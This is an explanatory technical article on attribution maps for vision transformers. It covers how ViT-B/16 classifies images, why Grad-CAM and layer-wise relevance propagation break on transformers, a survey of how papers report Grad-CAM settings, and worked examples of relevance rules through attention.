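# Relevance propagation and class activation maps for vision transformers

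## How a vision transformer classifies an image, and what an attribution map claims

A vision transformer is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into square patches, turning each patch into a vector, and combining information across those vectors over a series of layers. An attribution map gives each pixel or patch a score for its part in a chosen class score, and is usually displayed as a heatmap. Two well-known families of methods for making such maps, class activation maps and layer-wise relevance propagation, date from 2015 and 2016, when convolutional networks dominated image recognition. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image and stores each filter's responses in a grid, called a feature map or channel, whose positions correspond to positions in the image. Both families rely on properties of convolutional networks that vision transformers mostly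 lack.

### One image through ViT-B/16

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced the standard vision transformer and kept it as close as possible to the transformer already in use for text. ViT-B/16 is their "Base" model with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Given a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it cuts out $224 \cdot 224 / 16^2 = 196$ patches, a 14 by 14 grid. Each patch holds $16 \cdot 16 \cdot 3 = 768$ numbers, and a learned linear map turns them into a token, a vector of width $D = 768$. (That the two numbers agree is a coincidence of this model. The "Large" version maps the same 768 numbers to 1,024.)

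The network places a class token, [CLS], in front of the 196 patch tokens. This token is a learned vector that starts out the same for every image. The network then adds a learned position embedding to each of the 197 tokens. Apart from the division into patches, these embeddings are the network's only source of information about the image's two-dimensional layout, and they contain none at the start of training.

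The tokens now pass through 12 blocks. Each block $\ell$ has two sub-layers, multi-head self-attention (MSA), which moves information between tokens, and a small two-layer network (MLP), which works on every token separately:

$$z'_\ell = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

LN is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of each token's 768 coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The term added at the end of each equation is the skip connection, so each sub-layer adds a correction to the token rather than replacing it.

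Inside the attention sub-layer, 12 attention heads run in parallel. Each head computes three vectors of width $D_h = 768/12 = 64$ from every token, a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, and then

$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q k^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = A v$$

The softmax turns each row of query-key products into positive weights that sum to one. A head's output for token $i$ is therefore an average of the value vectors of all 197 tokens, including its own, weighted by row $i$ of $A$. A learned matrix then combines the outputs of the 12 heads into one vector of width 768 per token. One image produces 144 attention matrices of size 197 by 197, 12 in each of 12 blocks.

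The MLP widens each token from 768 to 3,072 numbers, applies the GELU function and narrows it back to 768. GELU is similar to the older ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero, but GELU lets small negative values through.

After the last block, the network normalises the class token and multiplies it by a weight matrix, the linear head, to get one score per class. It does not use the final states of the 196 patch tokens. Dosovitskiy and colleagues took this readout from text models. They also tried averaging the patch tokens instead. This performed very poorly at first, but they found that the learning rate accounted for the whole difference between the two methods.

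### Three claims behind one heatmap

Suppose the network classifies an image as "boat" and an attribution map marks one patch in red. The mark could mean that the boat score is sensitive to the patch, that the patch contributed a certain share of the score, or that the boat is in that patch.

In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) distinguish sensitivity ("what makes this image more/less a car?") from contribution ("what makes this image a car?"). Sensitivity comes from the derivative of the score with respect to each input, while contributions are shares that add up to the score. A sensitivity map and a contribution map can therefore highlight different inputs and both be correct. For example, if $f = 0.1x_1 + 2x_2$, with $x_1 = 50$ and $x_2 = 1$, then $f = 7$. The derivatives are 0.1 and 2, so the sensitivity map highlights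 $x_2$. The contributions are 5 and 2, so the contribution map highlights $x_1$.

Localisation is a claim about the picture, so one can check it against a hand-drawn box without running the model. A map can fail this check and still describe the model perfectly. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate map of its decision marks the water. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of 57 papers on such methods, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) likewise observe that a visually sharp map can be unfaithful to the model, and that a faithful one can expose an unwanted shortcut.

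Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, note that it is unclear whether a map locating an object should cover all of its pixels or only the few places that lead the model to choose its label. They leave the question open and aim for good results on the field's accepted benchmarks. This is practical, but the meaning of a benchmark score then depends on which claim the benchmark tests.

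### Grad-CAM on the network it was built for

The original class activation map, or CAM, needs a convolutional network of one particular shape. The last layer produces feature maps $A^k$, the network averages each map over its $Z$ positions, and the score for class $c$ is a weighted sum of the averages. Because both operations are sums, one can swap their order:

$$y^c = \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

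The inner sum on the right is a number for each position, and those numbers are the map.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the restriction on shape by replacing the classifier's weights with gradients. For each channel, Grad-CAM averages the derivative of the class score over all positions. It then uses the averages to weight the feature maps, and cuts off what is negative:

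$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

For a network with the architecture CAM requires, averaging gradients over positions loses no information. The first formula gives $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij} = w^c_k / Z$, which is the same at every position, so averaging leaves it unchanged. Grad-CAM then equals CAM up to the factor $1/Z$, which disappears when one rescales the map for display.

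In a small example with two channels on a 2 by 2 grid, channel 1 is 4 in the top-left corner and zero elsewhere, and channel 2 is 2 in the top-right and bottom-left corners and zero elsewhere. The class weights are 1 and −0.5. Both channels average to 1, so the score is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. The gradients are 0.25 at every position of channel 1 and −0.125 at every position of channel 2. Before the ReLU, the map is 1 in the top-left corner, −0.25 in the two neighbouring corners and 0 in the last. These values add up to the score, so in this special case the weighted sum is a true contribution map at the level of the last feature maps.

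The ReLU then sets the two negative values to zero, and the remaining values add up to 1. Selvaraju and colleagues use it to improve localisation, because negative values probably belong to other objects in the picture. Without the ReLU, the error in locating the object on a standard ImageNet test rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. The ReLU therefore makes the map much better at locating the object, but the map no longer accounts for negative contributions to the class score.

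In networks without CAM's architecture, averaging the gradient over positions loses information. When further nonlinear layers come between the feature maps and the score, the gradient can differ from position to position. A channel whose gradient is +1 on the object and −1 on an equally large background gets a weight of zero and drops out of the map, even if it strongly affected the score in both places.

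### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) sets out to deliver contributions from the start. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, begin with the class score $f(x)$, treat it as the relevance of the output, and pass it backward one layer at a time. They require the total to stay the same at every layer $l$, a condition known as conservation:

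$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_k R^{(l+1)}_k = \sum_i R^{(l)}_i = \dots = \sum_d R^{(1)}_d$$

For a linear layer in which input $i$ has activation $a_i$ and reaches output $k$ through the weight $w_{ik}$, the generic rule splits the relevance of $k$ in proportion to what each input put in:

$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}} R_k$$

Relevance passes unchanged through an element-wise function such as ReLU or GELU. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) restates this identity rule for transformers.

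Suppose a layer has inputs $a_1 = 2$ and $a_2 = 1$, and outputs $p$ and $q$ with relevance 4 and 2. The weights into $p$ are 3 and 2, so the inputs contribute 6 and 2 to it. The weights into $q$ are 1 and 2, so the inputs contribute 2 each. Output $p$ passes back $4 \cdot 6/8 = 3$ to the first input and $4 \cdot 2/8 = 1$ to the second, while $q$ passes back 1 to each. The inputs therefore receive relevance 4 and 2, which add up to 6, the same total as the outputs.

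If the second weight into $p$ changes from 2 to −5.9 and relevance 1 arrives at $p$ alone, the contributions 6 and −5.9 sum to 0.1, and the rule returns 60 and −59. Conservation holds, but each share is about sixty times as large in magnitude as the relevance being divided. If the weight is −6.1 instead, the sum becomes −0.1, and the rule returns −60 and 61 for the same relevance. The input that seemed to support the class now seems to oppose it. When the sum is exactly zero, the rule is undefined, as Bach and colleagues acknowledge.

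ReLU networks have a way out. Their activations are never negative, so the sign of a contribution is simply the sign of its weight, and one can split the relevance among the positive weights only. Montavon and colleagues present this as one setting of a family, the αβ-rule, which distributes α times the relevance over positive contributions and takes back β times the relevance over negative ones, with α − β = 1. With the weights 3 and −5.9 and an arriving relevance of 1, the rules give:

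| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 60 | −59 | 1 |
| Positive-only (α = 1, β = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

All three conserve relevance but distribute it differently. Bach and colleagues acknowledged that conservation neither determines a unique answer nor guarantees a meaningful one. They give the example of a rule that divides the score among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of their contributions. This rule conserves relevance exactly, but it marks every input as evidence for the predicted class, even those that counted against it.

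The positive-only rule can be justified for ReLU neurons with zero or negative bias, where it matches a first-order Taylor expansion of the neuron's relevance around a nearby point where that relevance is zero. This derivation requires non-negative activations, but in a vision transformer GELU, layer normalisation and the skip connections all produce negative ones. An activation of −1 with a weight of −2 adds 2 to the sum, but a rule based only on the sign of the weight excludes it. With a weight of +2, the same activation subtracts 2, yet it is included as a positive contribution. Chefer and colleagues fix this for linear layers by selecting on the sign of the product of activation and weight instead. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of the field, states that LRP can in principle run on any feedforward network, but that its efficient, theoretically justified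 rules are for networks built from ReLUs.

### Where the transformer breaks the assumptions

Changing how one handles signs is not enough, because three parts of the architecture have no counterpart in the derivations above.

In a linear layer the weight is fixed, so all the relevance can go to the input. In the attention product $Av$, the attention weights $A$ and the values $v$ both depend on the image, so either could receive relevance. For example, if an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, and the result, 2, has relevance 2, then treating either factor as fixed gives the other a relevance of 2. Doing this for both assigns a total of 4. Chefer and colleagues prove that the generic rule does not, in general, conserve relevance through a matrix product, and later methods differ largely in how they divide it. Layer normalisation contains a similar product, since it multiplies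 a centred token by the inverse of that token's own standard deviation.

Adding signed tensors causes another problem. ViT-B/16 has 24 skip connections, two per block, and each adds two vectors whose coordinates may have opposite signs. When two values nearly cancel, as 6 and −5.9 do, splitting relevance in proportion to them produces large shares of opposite sign. The addition has no weights, so filtering weights cannot prevent this. Chefer and colleagues illustrate the problem with $e^a$ and $1 - e^a$, which always sum to 1. At $a = 5$, a relevance of 1 splits into about 148 and −147.

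The third is that the model reads its output from one token. Grad-CAM's average over positions was exact because the score was an average over positions. ViT-B/16 computes its score from the class token alone, so the gradient of the score with respect to the patch tokens leaving the last block is zero. At earlier points the gradient is nonzero but varies from patch to patch, and it is an open choice which of those points should stand in for the feature maps. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds no single equivalent in the architecture. The single-token readout also affects LRP. All its relevance starts at the class token and can reach a patch only through attention, and any relevance left on the class token at the input belongs to a learned constant, not to any part of the image.

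## Grad-CAM on a vision transformer: choosing the feature map

In a convolutional network, Grad-CAM usually takes its feature maps from the last convolutional layer. Using the obvious counterpart in ViT-B/16, the output of the last block, gives an empty map, even though its 196 patch tokens fit a 14 by 14 grid with 768 channels. Common fixes take the features from other points in the network, and these fixes produce different maps from one another.

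### The blank map at the last block

Chefer and colleagues point out that the classifier uses only the class token, so the class score has zero gradient at all of the last block's output patch tokens. Grad-CAM averages these gradients to get its channel weights, so the weights and the map are all zero for any image and class.

One could instead take the channel weights from the gradient at the class token, which is not zero. Wall and colleagues list this as one of two ways to weight the features. At the last block, each patch's value is then the dot product of its final token with that gradient. The map is no longer blank, and it may look sensible if patch tokens on the object resemble the class token. But it cannot show how much each patch contributed to the score, because replacing the final patch tokens with random numbers would change the map completely and leave the score exactly the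 same.

The features therefore have to come from a point where the patches can still affect the class token. The last such point is the attention sub-layer of block 12, where the class token collects value vectors from all 197 tokens. One common fix is to use the attention weights from this sub-layer as the feature map, and another is to use the tokens that enter it.

### Attention heads as channels

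Chefer and colleagues build the feature map from the last block's attention matrices. From each head they keep the class token's row, which holds its attention weights over all tokens, and drop the entry for the class token itself. The remaining 196 weights form a 14 by 14 grid. ViT-B/16 has 12 heads, so the feature map has 12 channels, and Grad-CAM runs on it as usual.

The gradient in this version has a simple form. Let $a^h_i$ be the weight that the class token gives to token $i$ in head $h$, let $v^h_i$ be that token's value vector, and let $g_h$ be the gradient of the class score with respect to the head's output for the class token. That output is $\sum_i a^h_i v^h_i$, so

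$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial a^h_i} = g_h \cdot v^h_i, \qquad \alpha_h = \frac{1}{196}\sum_{i} g_h \cdot v^h_i, \qquad L_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_h \alpha_h\, a^h_i\Big)$$

where the sum in the middle runs over the patches. The product $g_h \cdot v^h_i$ measures whether the content of patch $i$ raises or lowers the class score. Averaging replaces it with one number per head. The map then shows where the heads with a positive average looked, without regard to what they found there.

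Suppose a single head gives two patches weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and their products $g \cdot v$ are 3 and −1. To first order, the patches contribute 1.8 and −0.4 to the class score. Grad-CAM multiplies both weights by the average product, 1, so it scores the patches 0.6 and 0.4 and shows the second patch as evidence for the class even though it lowers the class score.

Something similar may explain a result on text. Chefer and colleagues found that Grad-CAM often highlighted evidence for the opposite class in a BERT-based sentiment classifier. They did not test the cause, and averaging over value vectors is only one possible explanation.

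They present this version as the best way they found to apply Grad-CAM and use it as a baseline for their own method. Wall and colleagues object that such a baseline represents one particular implementation, since nobody has derived it as the transformer equivalent of Grad-CAM. The objection is fair, because this baseline uses 12 averaged attention rows, and a poor result for it does not carry over to versions that use the token features.

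### Embedding dimensions as channels

The other common fix stays closer to the original method. It takes the output of the first layer normalisation in the last block, just before attention, removes the class token, and treats the 768 embedding dimensions as channels. This is the standard method for vision transformers in pytorch-grad-cam, an open-source library of class activation methods. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 13 attribution methods on eight networks, uses it for ViT-B/16 because the final patch tokens receive no gradient.

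Patch tokens receive a gradient at the output of the normalisation before the last block's attention, because the attention sub-layer computes keys and values from them and the class token uses both. Ignoring the skip connection around the normalisation loses nothing, because it carries each patch token only to its own final state, which the classifier does not use.

A small example shows what Grad-CAM does with these gradients. Suppose one embedding dimension carries the evidence for the class, and two patches both have the value 1 in it. The class token gives the patches attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and ignores everything else. (The patches must differ in some other dimension, because two identical tokens would have identical keys and attract equal attention.) If the value vectors simply copy the evidence and the class score reads it off, then

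$$y^c = 0.9\,x_1 + 0.1\,x_2 = 1$$

Freezing the query-key path treats the attention weights 0.9 and 0.1 as constants, so the gradients at the two patches are also 0.9 and 0.1. Grad-CAM averages these gradients to 0.5 and multiplies each patch's feature by that average. HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, instead multiplies each patch's feature by its own gradient.

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
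| Attention weight | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Feature | 1 | 1 | |
| Grad-CAM (averaged gradient × feature) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| HiResCAM (own gradient × feature) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |

Setting the first patch's feature to zero would lower the score by 0.9, and setting the second's to zero would lower it by 0.1. HiResCAM assigns these values to the patches, while Grad-CAM assigns 0.5 to each, although both maps add up to the score. Grad-CAM would still assign 0.5 to each patch if the attention weights were 1 and 0, even though the class token would then not use the second patch.

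### What the average discards

The example generalises to the full layer. Let $x_i$ be the normalised token of patch $i$, and let $W_h$ be the matrix that turns tokens into the value vectors of head $h$. With the attention weights frozen, the gradient at patch $i$ and its average over the patches are

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x_i} = \sum_h a^h_i\, W_h^\top g_h, \qquad \frac{1}{196}\sum_i \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x_i} = \frac{1}{196}\sum_h \big(1 - a^h_{\text{CLS}}\big)\, W_h^\top g_h$$

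where $a^h_{\text{CLS}}$ is the weight that the class token gives to itself. The individual weights $a^h_i$ have vanished from the average. All that remains of the attention pattern is the total share that each head gives to the patches, and the map would be the same if each head spread that share evenly or put all of it on one corner of the image.

Freezing the attention weights affects Grad-CAM less than HiResCAM. If the same vector is added to the input of every key, all of the class token's query-key products shift by the same amount, and the softmax returns the same weights. The gradients that flow through the keys therefore sum to zero over the 197 tokens. Grad-CAM averages over only the 196 patches, which leaves a remainder from the class token's own key. HiResCAM doesn't average the gradients, so those at different patches don't cancel.

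The two repairs thus discard opposite halves of the same product. To first order, and again with frozen attention, patch $i$ contributes

$$\sum_h a^h_i \,(g_h \cdot v^h_i)$$

to the score. Grad-CAM on the attention rows keeps $a^h_i$ for every patch and averages the value term. Grad-CAM on the normalised tokens keeps the value term for every patch and averages the attention. If one multiplies elementwise instead, both feature maps give the expression above, apart from a small difference due to the constant that the layer adds to each value vector. The disagreement between the two repairs comes from the averaging, then, and much less from the choice of feature map.

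Averaging the gradient over patches loses no information in a network built for the original CAM, but here it discards variation that comes from the attention weights, which determine how much the class token took from each patch. Averaging does smooth out gradients that fluctuate from patch to patch. It also produces a map that marks every patch whose features resemble evidence for the class, whether or not the model used that patch, which could help the map cover a whole object. That may be part of the reason Grad-CAM can locate objects well on ViT-B/16, but a map that marks unused patches is a poor account of how the model reached its score.

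### Six places to read the features

The two repairs are only some of the options. Wall and colleagues distinguish six points in every transformer block where one could take a feature map. The last column of the table below, which follows from the architecture, shows whether the patches still receive a gradient at each point in the final block.

| Point | Content | Channels in ViT-B/16 | Gradient at the patches in block 12 |
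|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Tokens after the first layer normalisation | 768 | Yes |
| F2 | Attention matrices | 12 heads | In the class token's row only |
| F3 | Output of each head, before the heads are combined | 64 per head | None |
| F4 | Tokens after the second layer normalisation | 768 | None |
| F5 | Output of the MLP | 768 | None |
| F6 | Output of the block, after the second skip connection | 768 | None |

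From F3 onward, the remaining operations in block 12 process each token separately, so patch tokens can no longer affect the class token. This is why the two common fixes use F1 and F2. In blocks 1 to 11, all six points have usable gradients because later attention layers still pass information from the patches to the class token.

Wall and colleagues expect the later points in a block to have weaker spatial fidelity, because attention has by then mixed information from other patches into each token. They describe F1 as free of such mixing, which is true only of mixing within that block. A token that enters block 12 has already been through eleven rounds of attention, so its content may come from anywhere in the image, not just the patch at its grid position.

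The map depends not only on the point but also on the block and on whether the weights come from the averaged patch gradients or the class token's gradient. With 12 blocks, six points and two weightings, a single ViT-B/16 has 144 combinations, some of which give blank maps.

F2 and F3 also require choosing whether to sum the heads before or after the ReLU. If one head gives a patch a score of 2 and another gives it −3, summing first leaves −1, which the ReLU sets to zero. Applying the ReLU to each head first leaves 2, so the patch is highlighted.

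The map also depends on which score one differentiates. The original method uses the raw class score. CLIP-ES, a segmentation method built on the image-text model CLIP, takes its features from F1 in the last block, as pytorch-grad-cam does, but differentiates the score after a softmax over the classes. A patch then scores lower if it also gives evidence for competing classes. Two papers could therefore report the same layer and features and still show different maps.

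Turning the scores back into a picture is easier. ViT-B/16 has 197 tokens: 196 for the image patches, which form a 14 × 14 grid, and a class token, which has no place in that grid. Software drops the class token's score and arranges the rest row by row, in patch order. It then enlarges the grid to the size of the image and rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. Rescaling hides how large the values were, so a map of tiny residual scores can look as vivid as a map of large ones.

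To show how much the choices matter, Wall and colleagues computed maps across all blocks and all six points for one photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier, which ViT-B/16 had classified correctly. Some maps highlighted the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and a few looked almost inverted. Intermediate blocks often gave more plausible maps than the last block, where some were nearly blank.

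A single photograph cannot show which setting is best, but it does show that someone who tries several settings and keeps the most convincing map can easily get one that highlights the dog. Selecting maps this way favours those that highlight the object, whether or not the model relied on it.

### What published papers report

If the choices matter this much, a paper that shows a Grad-CAM map of a vision transformer should state them. Wall and colleagues checked whether papers do. In April 2026 they searched Google Scholar for papers from 2021 onward that mention both Grad-CAM and vision transformers, and kept those available from the NeurIPS proceedings, the journal *IEEE Access* or the open archive of the main computer vision conferences. They screened the remaining 550 or so by hand and found 175 that had applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to a vision transformer, counting hybrids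 and image-text models as vision transformers.

They sorted the 175 papers by what each one cites for its method:

| What the paper cites or explains | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only Grad-CAM or variants designed for convolutional networks | 101 | 58% |
| A justified or explicitly adopted version for vision transformers | 26 | 15% |
| A version for vision transformers, without saying that it was used | 18 | 10% |
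| Only the pytorch-grad-cam code repository | 17 | 10% |
| Nothing on Grad-CAM | 13 | 7% |

These citation counts measure only indirectly how well papers document their maps. The audit doesn't report how many of the 175 papers specify the layer, the treatment of the class token or the method of aggregation, and its table of papers has no columns for these details. A paper in the largest group could describe its layer in full and still cite only the original method. Code published with a paper may also specify what the text leaves out, as Wall and colleagues acknowledge.

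Of the 26 papers in the second row, 13 introduced or adequately described a distinct method of their own. Wall and colleagues analysed these 13 in detail, which provides more direct evidence. Going by the papers they name under each problem, five do not give the exact point from which they take features, three are unclear about the class token, and five leave part of the aggregation implicit. Seven have at least one of these gaps. Since these 13 are the best-documented methods in the collection, the remaining papers are unlikely to do better on average.

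One of the 13 is SE-ViT, a classifier of lung nodules. Its heatmap formula averages the gradient over a token's embedding dimensions, which gives one weight per patch, whereas Grad-CAM has one per channel. It then multiplies each patch's feature vector by its weight and adds up the patches. Taken literally, this sum yields a single vector with no positions, so some unstated step must produce the heatmap, and readers can't tell from the paper what the bright areas measure.

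The 13 methods also differ in how they compute Grad-CAM. Six use token features and seven use attention maps. Most of the attention-based methods multiply each attention weight by its own gradient instead of averaging the gradients, and a method for adversarial attacks does the same with token features. These methods are closer to HiResCAM and, in the worked example, would separate the patch at 0.9 from the patch at 0.1. The literature uses the same name for their maps as for maps that would not separate the two patches.

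An unstated layer or weighting has limited consequences for most of the 175 papers, because 135 use the maps only as illustrations. Another 23 build Grad-CAM into a larger system, for example to propose regions for segmentation, and 17 use it for quantitative analysis. In these 40 papers, the choice of layer or weighting can change the reported results.

### Grad-CAM++ and its unstable weights

Grad-CAM++ was designed to improve on the plain average by giving each position its own weight. For channel $k$ and class score $Y^c$ it computes

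$$w^c_k = \sum_{i,j} \alpha^{kc}_{ij}\, \text{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right), \qquad \alpha^{kc}_{ij} = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}}{2\,\dfrac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2} + \sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}\,\dfrac{\partial^3 Y^c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^3}}$$

It then uses $w^c_k$ in place of Grad-CAM's averaged gradient. The weight can become very large or flip sign when the denominator is near zero. Suppose the second derivative at some position is 1, the third derivative is −1, and the channel's activations sum to 1.9. The denominator is $2 - 1.9 = 0.1$, and the weight is 10. If a slight change to the image raises the sum to 2.1, the denominator becomes −0.1 and the weight becomes −10. Layer-wise relevance propagation has the same weakness when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel.

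Nishankar and colleagues assessed the effect with Max-Sensitivity, which measures how much a map changes under small perturbations of the input. Lower values mean a more stable map. Their main experiment used 1,000 images, with three perturbations each. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM averaged 1.94 and Grad-CAM++ averaged 17.18. On Swin-B, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows, the two were almost equal at 0.204 and 0.206.

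An average like 17.18 can come from a few extreme images, so they repeated the comparison on 100 images with their own implementation of both methods and reported medians:

| Network | Attention | Grad-CAM, mean of 1,000 | Grad-CAM++, mean of 1,000 | Grad-CAM, median of 100 | Grad-CAM++, median of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None (convolutional) | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| ViT-B/16 | Global | 1.94 | 17.18 | 0.24 | 2.03 |
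| Swin-B | Within windows | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| PVT-v2 | Global, with reduced keys and values | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| MaxViT-S | Local blocks and a global grid | 0.29 | 1.74 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | Global, linear | 1.19 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 0.71 |

Extreme images account for much of the average on ViT-B/16. In the smaller run, Grad-CAM++ had a mean of 18.1 and a median of 2.03, and one image reached 523. The median is still more than eight times that of Grad-CAM, so the instability extends beyond a few outliers. Grad-CAM++ also returned constant maps, which highlight no region, for 12 of the 100 images on ViT-B/16 and for 78 on MaxViT-S.

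Nishankar and colleagues attribute the pattern to global attention. They argue that a softmax over the whole image makes the score depend on every token, so the sum in the denominator includes many terms of different sign, which can cancel the second derivative. With local attention, they say, the sum has fewer terms and the denominator stays away from zero. Grad-CAM avoids the problem because it averages first derivatives and never divides by them.

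Grad-CAM++'s formula implies that it can fail in this way. The claim that global attention triggers the failure is less certain, because the paper reports no measurements of the denominators and its experiment makes the claim hard to test. On ViT-B/16, the feature map comes from before the last attention layer, so the gradient passes through a softmax. On the other transformers, it comes from the end of the network, with no attention between the features and the score. Swin-B and ViT-B/16 therefore differ in where the method reads its features as well as in their type of attention. MaxViT-S is also a problem for the claim, because Grad-CAM++ is unstable on it even though the derivatives pass through no attention layer.

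EfficientViT-B1 also has global attention, yet Grad-CAM++ is about as stable on it as Grad-CAM by both the main average and the later median. Grad-CAM has other difficulties with linear attention. In the smaller run, however, one extreme image raised the mean for Grad-CAM++ to 276. A direct test would apply both methods at the same relative point in each network and record how often the denominator comes close to zero.

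The ranking of the two methods on ViT-B/16 holds in both experiments, so it is better supported than the explanation for it. The absolute values are much less reliable. Plain Grad-CAM's mean was 1.94 in the main experiment, which used pytorch-grad-cam, and 0.27 in the smaller one. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this sevenfold difference to the implementation and the choice of target layer.

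## Relevance through attention: matrix products and the softmax

Unlike Grad-CAM, LRP does not require choosing a layer, because it propagates relevance back through every operation in the network. Each operation needs a rule, and an attention head contains three operations that the rules for convolutional networks do not cover: the product of queries and keys, the softmax, and the product of attention weights and values. The proposed rules for these operations give different results even on an example with two tokens.

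### Why a matrix product doubles relevance

Suppose the class token attends to two patches. The query-key products, or logits, are $\ln 3$ for patch 1 and 0 for patch 2, so the softmax gives attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Each value vector has a single coordinate, 2 for patch 1 and 4 for patch 2. The head's output is $0.75 \cdot 2 + 0.25 \cdot 4 = 2.5$, and a relevance of 1 is propagated to this output from the layers above.

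For an operation with inputs $x_j$ and outputs $L_i$, the generic LRP rule is

$$R_j = \sum_i x_j \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial x_j} \frac{R_i}{L_i}$$

In a linear layer the derivative is the weight, which gives the usual proportional split. A product of two activation matrices has two sets of inputs, and the rule applies to each in turn. If an output of 2.5 has a relevance of 1, and patch 1 contributes 1.5 of that output and patch 2 contributes 1, the attention weights receive relevances of 0.6 and 0.4. The values enter the same two terms, so they also receive 0.6 and 0.4, and the total relevance doubles from 1 to 2.

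The doubling does not depend on these numbers. For $O = AV$, with $O_{ij} = \sum_k A_{ik} V_{kj}$, the total relevance that the rule gives to $A$ is

$$\sum_{i,k} \sum_j \frac{A_{ik} V_{kj}}{O_{ij}} R_{ij} = \sum_{i,j} R_{ij}\, \frac{\sum_k A_{ik} V_{kj}}{O_{ij}} = \sum_{i,j} R_{ij}$$

The total for $V$ contains the same terms, so each factor receives all the relevance that arrived. Chefer and colleagues prove in a lemma that the generic rule fails to conserve relevance for products. The same lemma shows that the rule does conserve relevance for sums, because the fractions $u/(u+v)$ and $v/(u+v)$ add up to 1.

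ViT-B/16 has 12 blocks, so the error can compound. Some relevance bypasses each attention sub-layer through the skip connection, but relevance that went through all 12 value products would grow by a factor of $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ if no other operation changed the total. The query-key products would add further doublings.

### Splitting the relevance in half

Chefer and colleagues restore the total by rescaling. If $R^u$ and $R^v$ are the relevances that the generic rule assigns to the two factors, and $R$ is the relevance that arrived, the first factor receives

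$$\bar R^u_j = R^u_j \cdot \frac{\left|\sum R^u\right|}{\left|\sum R^u\right| + \left|\sum R^v\right|} \cdot \frac{\sum R}{\sum R^u}$$

and the second receives the same expression with $u$ and $v$ exchanged. They use this normalisation for skip connections as well, where the two sums usually differ. In a matrix product both sums equal the total that arrived, so the formula always reduces to multiplication by one half. In the example, the attention weights receive 0.3 and 0.2, and so do the values.

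This fixes the total but leaves half of the relevance on the attention weights, which are not inputs to the network. Chefer and colleagues use that half directly, building their map from the relevance of the attention matrices multiplied by gradients. A method that propagates relevance all the way back to the patches must either propagate the weights' half through the softmax or assign the weights no relevance.

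### Treating the attention weights as constants

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, chose to give the weights none. When they compute an explanation, they treat the attention weights as fixed numbers. The head is then an ordinary linear layer from values to outputs, and the rule for linear layers applies:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\, p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\, p_{i'j}} R(y_j)$$

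Here $p_{ij}$ is the weight that output token $j$ gives to input token $i$. In the example, the values receive 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1, and the queries and keys receive nothing. Later papers call this rule CP-LRP, after the "conservative propagation" in the paper's subtitle.

Ali and colleagues arrived at the rule by analysing a simpler method, Gradient × Input, which multiplies each input by the derivative of the score with respect to it. This method gives the values the same relevance as the frozen rule does, but it also sends relevance through the softmax to the logits. If $a_i$ is the attention weight of patch $i$, $v_i$ its value and $o$ the output, the derivative of the output with respect to logit $i$ is $a_i(v_i - o)$. For patch 1 this is $0.75 \cdot (2 - 2.5) = -0.375$, which is negative because raising its logit draws attention away from the larger value. Multiplying by the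 logit, $\ln 3 \approx 1.099$, and dividing by the output gives a relevance of −0.165. The logit of patch 2 is zero, so it receives no relevance.

The logits are products of queries and keys, so Gradient × Input counts the −0.165 twice, and the total is $1 - 0.33 = 0.67$ instead of 1. Ali and colleagues prove that the discrepancy is, in general, twice the covariance between the logits and the token contents, taken over the attention weights and multiplied by the gradient at the output. In the example, the covariance of logits and values is −0.412, so the discrepancy is $2 \cdot (-0.412)/2.5 = -0.33$. The network computes logits and values from the same tokens, so there is no reason to expect the covariance to be zero. The explanation therefore overstates the relevance of some heads and understates that of others.

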